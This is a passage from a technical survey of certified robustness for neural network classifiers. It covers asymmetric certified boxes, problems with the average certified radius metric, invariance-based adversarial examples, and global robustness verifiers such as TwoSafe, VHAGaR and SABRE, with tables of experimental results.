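Li and colleagues calculated both measures for their own boxes. The table shows averages over pairs of digit images. Boxes are more alike when their cosine similarity is higher and their Wasserstein distance is lower.

| Network | Training | Cosine similarity of total widths | Wasserstein distance, total widths | Wasserstein distance, upward minus downward limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
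| Fully connected, 500 neurons per layer | Ordinary | 0.983 | 0.045 | 0.039 |
| Fully connected, 500 neurons per layer | Adversarial | 0.997 | 0.026 | 0.076 |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 0.930 | 0.034 | 0.067 |
| Convolutional | Adversarial | 0.923 | 0.057 | 0.083 |

By both measures, adversarial training made the total widths more alike for the fully connected network. This supports Liu's conclusion for the kind of network Liu tested. But the balance between upward and downward limits became less alike, as it did in seven of the eight networks in Li's experiment. A common picture may therefore show which features are sensitive without showing which direction is dangerous for a particular image.

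#### Whether the shapes point to real weaknesses

Li and colleagues also checked whether features with small limits are useful to an attacker. They modified existing attacks to focus their changes on those features, then compared the results with the original attacks. In one test on a convolutional MNIST network, every version of the attack fooled the network on every image. The table shows the average size of the changes, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

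| Features changed | Total change ($\ell_1$) | Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) | Largest change to one pixel ($\ell_\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28.8 | 2.22 | 0.58 |
| Smallest non-uniform limits | 22.7 | 2.79 | 0.87 |
| Smallest asymmetric limits | 19.5 | 3.04 | 1.11 |

The asymmetric limits reduced the total change by about a third, but increased both the Euclidean length and the largest pixel change. The comparison also favours the guided attacks, because the original attack minimizes Euclidean length rather than total change. On a small fully connected network, the non-uniform and asymmetric limits gave almost the same total change, 18.6 and 18.2 respectively.

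None of these results contradicts a certified radius, since every successful attack went outside the certified ball. But they suggest that the shapes contain information about where a network is weak, and that separate directions sometimes add to that information.

#### When a large volume conceals a small limit

Asymmetric regions provide this information only if someone looks at the individual limits. Papers usually summarize a box by its volume or mean width, which can hide a weak feature even more than a radius does. If one pixel's interval in a 784-pixel box shrinks to a thousandth of its width, the mean width falls by less than 1%. A limit in one direction can even fall to zero without changing the width, if the opposite limit grows to match. Reporting the smallest upward and downward limits alongside the mean width would show how much room the box guarantees in every direction, as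 a certified radius does.

### What an average over inputs conceals

Many papers on randomized smoothing compare methods by average certified radius. This is the mean certified radius over all test inputs, counting inputs the smoothed classifier gets wrong as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using this metric. They found ten papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 that used customized models and claimed the best results so far. Seven of them based that claim only on the average radius.

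A useless classifier can have a larger average radius than an accurate one. Suppose the inputs are split evenly between two classes and the noise level is $\sigma = 1$. One classifier always predicts the same class, so its vote is unanimous on every input and correct on half of them. Another classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every input correctly, so its majority vote is always right. With 100,000 copies per input, the average radius is about 1.9 for the constant classifier and less than 1.29 for the other.

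The ranking also depends on the number of copies. Sun and colleagues calculate that the constant classifier has the higher average with 50 copies (0.565 to 0.544), the lower average with 100 (0.750 to 0.756), and the higher average again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909). Its average is also higher with any larger number. More copies allow a larger radius for a unanimous vote, so the constant classifier's average can grow without limit.

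Improvements on easy inputs can raise the average radius as much as corrections do, because each input's radius, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, rises steeply when the vote is nearly unanimous. Raising the correct class's share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about $0.7\sigma$ to an input's radius. Raising it from 0 to 0.76 adds about the same amount, even though this also corrects a wrong answer.

To test how much this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that favours easy images. It discards hard training images after an initial period, shows the network the easy ones more often, and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify them. The table compares this method with ordinary training on noisy images for CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 1$.

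| Measure | Ordinary noisy training | Training on easy images |
|---|---|---|
| Average certified radius | 0.534 | 0.844 |
| Accuracy at radius 0 | 51.5% | 42.0% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 1 | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 2.5 | 2.3% | 16.1% |

The average rose by 58%, while the network's accuracy fell almost ten percentage points below that of ordinary training. The gains at large radii are real, but someone who needs protection at a small radius would choose the network with the lower average. Sun and colleagues, who accept that the field has made progress at large radii, give the example of a face recognition system that scores well on average but never learns to recognize certain difficult faces.

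*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a geometric reason for such losses. If the inputs of one class occupy a narrow region, most noisy copies of them fall outside it, and the smoothed classifier assigns less space to that class. With enough noise, the region disappears. In the paper's experiments, the average certified radius nevertheless kept rising until the noise level was somewhere between 0.5 and 1. Inputs in narrow regions can therefore lose their protection while the average improves.

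Certified accuracy at a fixed radius avoids this distortion. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the full distribution of vote shares if the number of noisy copies varies. But certified accuracy does not show which inputs lack protection, or whether they belong mainly to one class.

The same inputs often remain unprotected under different methods. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares networks from six certified training methods on 10,000 handwritten digits. The number of digits that none of the six networks certified was consistently higher than it would be if the methods failed independently, and so was the number that all six certified. For example, if failures were independent, two networks that each certify 90% of the digits would both fail on only 1%. The overlap suggests that some inputs are inherently hard to certify, so switching to another method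 may not protect them.

Asymmetric regions do not solve this problem, because an average over boxes can also hide inputs with very small boxes. In Li's experiments, the averages cover only images that the network classified correctly, so misclassified images do not lower them. Mean width also averages over the features of each box, so a high mean can hide both inputs with small boxes and features with narrow ranges in other inputs.

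### When the correct answer changes inside the region

A certificate proves that the network's answer stays the same, which is useful only if the correct answer also stays the same. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the second condition a subtle assumption behind the usual definition of robustness. If a change turns a picture of a three into a picture of a five, a network that still outputs "three" counts as robust under that definition even though its answer is wrong.

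In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. The perturbation changes the correct answer but not the network's, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. A sound certificate guarantees that the network's answer stays the same throughout a region. This rules out ordinary adversarial examples there, but it also guarantees that the network is wrong on any invariance-based ones.

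#### A certified network that disagrees with people

Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariance-based examples among handwritten digits. Their program took a digit, found a similar-looking digit of another class, and moved the first image towards the second without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. One author also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

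With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a limit of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits. With a limit of 0.4, it succeeded on 37%, and the handmade changes succeeded on 88%. These limits are very large, because at 0.5 every image could turn uniformly grey, so no classifier could be robust at that radius around images of two different classes.

The researchers then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as its certificates would suggest. But it agreed with people's new labels on only 63% of these images and 12% of the handmade ones, so the proofs, though correct, often guaranteed the wrong label.

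Adversarial training made networks more prone to such errors, even though the researchers did not design the images for any particular network. On the images that people relabelled at a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained against changes of up to 0.3 never did. This comparison rests on at most a few dozen images, but in a wider series of networks, those trained against larger changes also matched people's labels less often. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already shown that robustness to one kind of example can increase vulnerability to the other.

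#### Why changing the radius does not solve it

Suppose the nearest image that people would assign to another class is at distance $\epsilon^*$ from the input. A certified ball with a larger radius contains that image, so the certificate guarantees a wrong answer there. A smaller ball avoids this error but may exclude more distant images that people would still assign to the original class, and the network can misclassify those.

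This conflict is unavoidable with ordinary distances because they do not match human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes of the same Euclidean length to a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds noise that people hardly notice. A distance that always ranked images of the same class as closer than images of different classes would remove the conflict. But finding one would be as hard as classification itself, since anyone who had it could classify a new image by its nearest labelled example.

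Training on both kinds of example helps only partly. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues asked ten people to label 500 altered digits, because the labels from Tramèr's program were often wrong. They then trained a network on these digits and ordinary adversarial examples at the same time. The table shows accuracy on 100 examples of each kind.

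| Training | Ordinary adversarial examples | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial examples | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds together | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Combined training gives a more balanced result, but it does worse than ordinary training on one kind and worse than adversarial training on the other. These accuracies were measured under attack and are not certified.

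#### Smaller radii and colour photographs

The problem also occurs at the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images that the network misclassified. By the researchers' criteria, 727 of these images no longer fitted their original label. Of those, 39% appeared to show an object of another class, and some showed no clear object.

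The team estimated that people would classify only about 90% of all the attacked images correctly. This figure is rough because there were only three human judges, all from the research team. The network was not certified. It had already misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images before the attack, and the attack changed its answer on the other 2,000 or so. No certificate at 8/255 could be valid for the network on those images. A network with 100% certified accuracy at this radius would have to keep the original answer even on images that now appear to show something else, so perfect certified accuracy at 8/255 may be the wrong goal.

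#### What asymmetric regions change

Asymmetric regions can make this problem worse if the network determines their shape. Li's and Liu's programs both enlarge a box as long as they can prove that the network's answer stays the same, but they don't check whether the correct answer does too. If a network ignores a feature that matters to people, the box can widen along that feature and extend further into images of other classes.

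Adversarially trained networks require particular caution. Liu and colleagues suggest that these networks have larger boxes because they ignore irrelevant features, but Tramèr and colleagues found that they can also ignore relevant ones. Either behavior could explain a large box, and determining which one does would require people to label images inside the box.

A region based on knowledge of the task can avoid the problem. It does so for monotone malware detectors because adding harmless code to a malicious app does not make the app harmless. In Li's example, where numbers above 100 count as large, a region around 101 that extends upward without limit contains only large numbers, while a ball of radius 2 also contains 99.5. Letting the region extend further in some directions than others helps here because its shape is then based on the correct labels instead of the network's predictions.

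### Inputs without a certificate

A certificate gives little information even about the robustness of other inputs in its region. The two-neuron network has a certified radius of almost 0.175 at $(0.5, 0.5)$ under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The input $(0.66, 0.5)$ lies inside that ball and receives the same answer, but its radius is only 0.015. In general, if an input has a certified radius $r$, another input at distance $d$ from it has a radius of at least $r - d$, a bound that falls to zero at the edge of the ball.

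Certified accuracy on a test set can be used to estimate certified accuracy on new inputs from the same source. With 10,000 test images and a certified accuracy of 66%, the sampling error is about one percentage point. The estimate does not apply to images from a different source. It also does not apply when an attacker can choose which image to alter, because the attacker can start from one of the 34% without a certificate.

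Standard test sets cover only a narrow range of inputs. Tramèr and colleagues point out that MNIST digits are centred and upright, so even an unlimited number of them might never include the images that exposed the certified network's errors. A network can also rely on regularities that exist only in the test set. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an eight in MNIST but would be a poor guide to handwriting in general.

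Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that a radius means little unless one knows how far apart the inputs normally are. A ball of radius 2 may contain a whole dataset or no other real input. Natural changes may also lie far outside any certified ball. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives the example of weather, which alters an image in ways that no simple distance describes.

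Asymmetric regions extend further than symmetric ones, but each is still certified for a single input, so each new input needs its own proof. Protecting inputs in advance requires a guarantee over all inputs, which per-input certificates don't provide.

#### Certifying inputs as they arrive

A system with a fast certification method can also compute a certificate for every input it receives. Cullen and colleagues warn that a certificate does not show whether an attacker has already altered the input, because an adversarial example can also be certified. They also note that an attacker can use certified radii to learn where not to search, and recommend showing the radii only to people with trusted access to the model.

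If the attacker's limit is known, however, a certificate at the received input is still useful, for the reason Bojchevski and colleagues give for added links. If the certified radius is at least that limit, the original input lies inside the certified ball and would have received the same answer, so the attack did not cause any error in the answer.

For an asymmetric threat, the system has to reverse the limits. If an attacker can raise a feature by 0.3 but lower it by only 0.1, the certificate at the received input must cover a decrease of 0.3 and an increase of 0.1. A box chosen for its volume may not include these changes, even if it is large.

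## Guarantees over all inputs: a confidence condition on one input or on both

A certificate for a single input proves local robustness. Global robustness is a guarantee for all inputs at once, including ones that nobody has seen yet. The most direct definition requires any two inputs at most $\epsilon$ apart to agree. If $c(x)$ is the network's answer at $x$, then

$$\|x - y\| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; c(x) = c(y) \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

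Only a classifier that assigns every input to the same class meets this requirement, so no useful classifier does. If a classifier assigns one input to class A and another to class B, we can move from the first to the second in a straight line, in steps no longer than $\epsilon$, for any positive $\epsilon$. The class must change between two consecutive points, which are at most $\epsilon$ apart. In the two-neuron network from the first section, for example, the input $(0.67, 0.5)$ has $s = 1.34$ and belongs to class A, while $(0.68, 0.5)$ has $s = 1.36$ and belongs to class B.

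### Two ways to exempt uncertain inputs

Networks are usually unsure near a decision boundary, so a workable definition can exempt inputs with low confidence. Confidence here means the largest softmax probability:

$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \max_j \frac{e^{z_j(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}.$$

With two classes, this equals $1/(1 + e^{-m(x)})$, where $m(x)$ is the margin. This value is 0.5 at the boundary and exceeds a threshold $\tau$ when the margin exceeds $\ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$.

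Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, put a confidence condition on one input:

$$\|x - y\| \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{conf}(x) > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; c(x) = c(y).$$

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues added a weaker definition with a condition on both inputs:

$$\|x - y\| \le \epsilon,\;\; \mathrm{conf}(x) > \tau \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{conf}(y) > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; c(x) = c(y).$$

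The one-input guarantee is the "asymmetric" guarantee from the first section, and the two-input guarantee is the "symmetric" one. Under the one-input guarantee, if the network is confident on an input, all of that input's neighbours get the same answer. The two-input guarantee requires this only for neighbours on which the network is also confident.

### The proof and the counterexample

The one-input guarantee implies the two-input guarantee. Suppose the one-input guarantee holds with threshold $\tau$, and take two inputs $x$ and $y$ at most $\epsilon$ apart, both with confidence above $\tau$. Because $x$ is confident, the network must give $y$ the same answer, whatever the confidence of $y$. The same argument proves the two-input guarantee for any threshold higher than $\tau$.

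A lemma in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) gives the stronger result that a one-input guarantee at distance $\epsilon$ implies a two-input guarantee at distance $2\epsilon$. If two confident inputs with different answers were at most $2\epsilon$ apart, the point halfway between them would be within $\epsilon$ of both, so the one-input guarantee would require it to have both answers. For this argument to work, the set of valid inputs must contain such halfway points, as a box does.

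The two-input guarantee, however, does not imply the one-input guarantee. Athavale and colleagues show this with a classifier that has one feature $x$ and the scores $(x, 0)$, and predicts the first class when $x \ge 0$. Its confidence exceeds 0.75 when $|x|$ exceeds $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Confident inputs with different predictions are therefore more than 2.19 apart, so the two-input guarantee holds for $\epsilon = 1.5$. The one-input guarantee fails because the input 1.1 has a confidence just above 0.75, and a change of 1.5 moves it to −0.4, where the classifier predicts the second class with a confidence of 0.60.

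The two-input guarantee does not flag a confidently answered input if a change of at most $\epsilon$ can change the answer, but only to an unconfident one. In the example, these are the inputs with $|x|$ between about 1.10 and 1.5, with confidence between 0.75 and 0.82. More confident inputs are too far from the boundary for such a change to alter their answer.

The gap can be much larger in other networks. Suppose a malware detector with two classes never answers "harmless" with confidence above 0.7. At a threshold of 0.75, all confident answers are "malicious", so the two-input guarantee holds for every $\epsilon$. It holds even if a tiny change to a file turns a "malicious" answer with confidence 0.999 into "harmless".

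### Rejecting unconfident answers

Athavale and colleagues argue that such changes are acceptable if the deployed system rejects unconfident answers, for example by passing them to a person. In their example, a network recognizes a dog with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. A system that rejects answers below 80% confidence would not act on the "cat" answer.

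Under this rule, the two-input guarantee prevents an attacker from turning one accepted answer into a different accepted answer. The one-input guarantee adds only that if the attacker gets the answer rejected, the rejected answer is still the original class. That could matter to a reviewer who sees the network's suggestion.

The defence fails if the system does not abstain. The system would then act on the answer "cat", and high confidence on the original image would not help, because the system receives only the altered image. An operator who acts on every answer therefore needs the one-input guarantee.

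Some attackers may want the system to abstain. Neither guarantee prevents this, because neither requires a confident input to stay confident. In the one-feature example, moving from 1.10 to 1.09 lowers the confidence below 0.75 without changing the class. The step-by-step argument also applies to the threshold, because it is a boundary between accepted and rejected inputs. If a system accepts some inputs and rejects others, some accepted inputs must lie within $\epsilon$ of rejected ones.

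A second, higher threshold could protect the inputs with the highest confidence from forced abstention. In the example, an input with a confidence above 0.93 stays at 0.75 or higher after any change of up to 1.5. The harm from forced abstention depends on how the system handles the inputs it abstains on. If a spam filter delivers messages it is unsure about, the attacker's spam gets through, and if it sends them to a person, the attacker can flood the reviewers.

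Both guarantees also depend on calibration. A network is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant changes the confidence but not the answers, so the true robust radius of every input stays the same. With scores $(10x, 0)$, the inputs 0.2 and −0.2 both have a confidence of 0.88, and the two-input guarantee fails at $\epsilon = 1.5$. With scores $(0.1x, 0)$ and inputs between −10 and 10, no confidence reaches 0.75, so both guarantees hold for every $\epsilon$ but apply to no inputs.

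Athavale and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that low-confidence networks can be vacuously safe. They respond that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and they leave calibration to other research. But a reader of the certificate still needs to know for what share of realistic inputs the network's confidence exceeds the threshold. Good calibration on ordinary data also doesn't show that confidence is reliable on inputs an attacker has chosen.

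### Abstention based on a certificate

Leino and colleagues build abstention into the network. Their definition of global robustness allows two nearby inputs to get different answers only if the network abstains on at least one of them. A network that always abstains satisfies this trivially, so the share of inputs a network answers correctly matters as much as the guarantee.

Their network abstains based on a certificate instead of a confidence threshold. If $K_i$ is a Lipschitz constant for the score of class $i$, the network answers $c$ only when

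$$z_c(x) > \max_{i \neq c}\left(z_i(x) + (K_i + K_c)\,r\right).$$

The right-hand side allows for the worst change in both scores within distance $r$. Every answered input therefore has a certified radius of at least $r$, and answered inputs of different classes are more than $2r$ apart.

For the one-feature classifier and $r = 0.75$, the network abstains only when $|x| \le 0.75$, and any two accepted inputs assigned to different classes are more than 1.5 apart. A confidence threshold of 0.75 would reject every input with $|x|$ up to 1.10. Multiplying the scores by a constant does not affect the rule, because the Lipschitz constants scale by the same factor. An attacker can still force the network to abstain.

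On MNIST, a network trained this way had a certified accuracy of 63% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58. Like other Lipschitz certificates, this one adds almost no computing time. The program estimates the constants with the power method, so it may underestimate them, as described earlier.

### How TwoSafe follows two inputs

Athavale and colleagues built TwoSafe, a tool that verifies an existing network by following two inputs and their difference through it together. TwoSafe represents each set of values as a zonotope, which is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding several fixed directions, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1.

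For a feature between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, TwoSafe writes the two inputs as

$$x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b',$$

where $a$, $b$ and $b'$ each range from −1 to 1. The shared number $a$ moves both inputs across the range, while $b$ and $b'$ move them separately. Their difference is $0.05(b - b')$, which never exceeds 0.1 in size. These formulas produce every pair of valid inputs at most 0.1 apart and no other pairs.

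Tracking the difference between two runs of the network directly gives much tighter limits than subtracting their output ranges. Over the whole unit square, a zonotope bounds the two-neuron network's output between 0 and 3, so subtracting two such ranges would allow the outputs to differ by up to 3. But if each feature changes by at most 0.1, the value entering each hidden neuron changes by at most 0.2. The ReLU never increases a difference, so the output changes by at most 0.4, compared with a true maximum of 0.2.

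At the output, TwoSafe uses linear programs to look for a violation. For each pair of different classes $j$ and $k$, it checks whether class $j$ can lead every rival by at least $\ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$ for the first input while class $k$ does the same for the second. For the one-input guarantee, class $k$ can lead by any amount. If no pair of classes can meet these conditions, the guarantee holds.

Otherwise, the tool runs the real network on the suggested pair of inputs. If the violation is not real, the tool halves the range of one of the numbers, such as $a$ or $b$, and checks both halves. Cutting the input space in two instead would miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

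### TwoSafe's results

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks with a limit of two hours per question. One predicts whether law students pass the bar exam. LHC classifies particles at CERN, ACAS Xu gives advice for avoiding aircraft collisions, and HAR recognizes human activities from wearable sensors. The table shows some of the results.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | $\epsilon$ | $\tau$ | One-input guarantee | Two-input guarantee |
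|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved, 1.5 s | proved, 2.0 s |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.7 | timed out | timed out |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | timed out | proved, 58 s |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | timed out | proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved, 6,742 s | proved, 6,355 s |
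| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | refuted, 11 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timed out | proved, 11 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved, 2.5 s | proved, 7.2 s |

TwoSafe proved only the two-input guarantee for LHC at 0.8, ACAS Xu at 0.6, and HAR at 0.9 with the larger distance. A time-out does not show that the one-input guarantee is false, so these cases show only that the weaker guarantee was easier to prove. For HAR at 0.6, the tool found two confident neighbours with different answers. Any such pair also violates the one-input guarantee, so both guarantees are false in this case, even though the tool ran out of memory when checking the one-input guarantee.

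The two-input guarantee is weaker than the one-input guarantee, which implies it, but it often took longer to prove. For LHC at 0.9, TwoSafe needed 38 seconds to prove the two-input guarantee and 0.7 seconds to prove the one-input guarantee. Trying the one-input guarantee first, with a short time limit, would often save time.

The ACAS Xu results may be vacuous. TwoSafe searched for inputs whose confidence exceeded the threshold and found some for every network except the ACAS Xu one. The ACAS Xu proof also covers only part of the input space, since three of the five features range over intervals no wider than 0.08. The HAR proof covers the whole normalized range, from −1 to 1 in all 561 features.

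### Other global verifiers

These tests compared TwoSafe only with the 2024 tool from Athavale and colleagues, which joins two copies of the network and passes them to the exact verifier Marabou. Marabou cannot handle softmax, so the tool uses a piecewise-linear approximation, which is almost exact for two classes but can have an error of up to 0.17 with three and about 0.33 with five. On LHC, the tool mostly reported false counterexamples, and on HAR it ran out of memory.

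In its original tests, on networks with up to 50 neurons, the 2024 tool proved a credit-risk network robust above a confidence of 0.75 and two other two-class networks robust above 0.5. With two classes, every input not on the decision boundary has a confidence above 0.5, so the guarantee at 0.5 is almost the same as requiring the network to give all nearby inputs the same class. It can hold only if changes to the continuous features almost never change the predicted class.

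*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) finds the lowest threshold at which a one-input guarantee holds. Its tool, VHAGaR, measures confidence by the margin instead of softmax. It searches for the largest margin among inputs that a permitted change can push to another class, so every input with a larger margin is safe. In the one-feature example with $\epsilon = 1.5$, this threshold is a margin of 1.5, or a softmax confidence of 0.82.

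VHAGaR describes both copies of the network in one mixed-integer program. To speed up the search, it adds known relations between the copies. For example, if a change blackens one corner of an image, neurons that don't depend on that corner have the same value in both copies. The solver keeps a lower bound from attacks it has found and an upper bound from its proof, so a user can stop it at any time and still have a valid guarantee. The tool also handles one-sided changes, such as brightening without darkening.

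The table shows average results for $\ell_\infty$ changes, with a three-hour limit for each pair of classes. The thresholds are percentages of the largest margin the network can produce for a class.

| Images | Neurons | $\epsilon$ | Threshold lies between | Highest margin in the dataset | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 100 | 0.05 | 57% and 58% | 73% | 3.9 min |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 100 | 0.1 | 80% and 81% | 73% | 0.4 min |
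| MNIST | 550 | 0.05 | 23% and 44% | 30% | 180 min |
| MNIST | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% and 25% | 42% | 4.9 min |
| Fashion-MNIST | 550 | 0.05 | 30% and 59% | 46% | 178 min |

A guarantee is useful only if real images have margins above its threshold. In the second row, even the dataset's highest margin is typically too small, so the guarantee covers almost no real images. VHAGaR's threshold must also hold for meaningless noise, so it can be higher than realistic images would require.

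The results also show that softmax confidence depends heavily on the scale of the scores. The network with 2,077 neurons has a largest margin of about 147, so its threshold is a margin of about 37, which corresponds to a softmax confidence within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. A one-input guarantee at 0.99 would be false for this network, because a small change can alter answers that are far more confident. The adversarially trained network has a largest margin of about 3.3, so its confidence hardly exceeds 0.96 and the same guarantee would be vacuous.

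VHAGaR had already handled 2,077 neurons when Athavale and colleagues described earlier global verifiers as limited to tens. A direct comparison of the two methods would have to account for their different measures of confidence and for the fact that VHAGaR checks one pair of classes at a time. A proof for margins can carry over to softmax, since a softmax confidence above $\tau$ implies a margin above $\ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$.

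Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use no confidence condition. Their tool, SABRE, tries to prove that a chosen output changes by at most $\delta$ whenever the input changes by at most $\epsilon$. If this holds for every score, the margin can fall by at most $2\delta$, so every answer with a margin above $2\delta$ is safe. This bound also limits how far an attacker can lower the margin to force an abstention, which the two confidence-based guarantees do not.

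SABRE tracks the difference between the two runs at each neuron, as TwoSafe does. When its bounds are too loose, it considers positive and negative differences separately. RaVeN, an older method without this splitting, solved 115 of 817 problems, and SABRE solved another 204. The networks had between 305 and 9,518 neurons. However, the image problems covered only pairs of inputs that both lie within 12/256 of one image at every pixel. Only the ACAS Xu problems covered the network's full operating ranges, and the two methods together solved 109 of those 230 problems.
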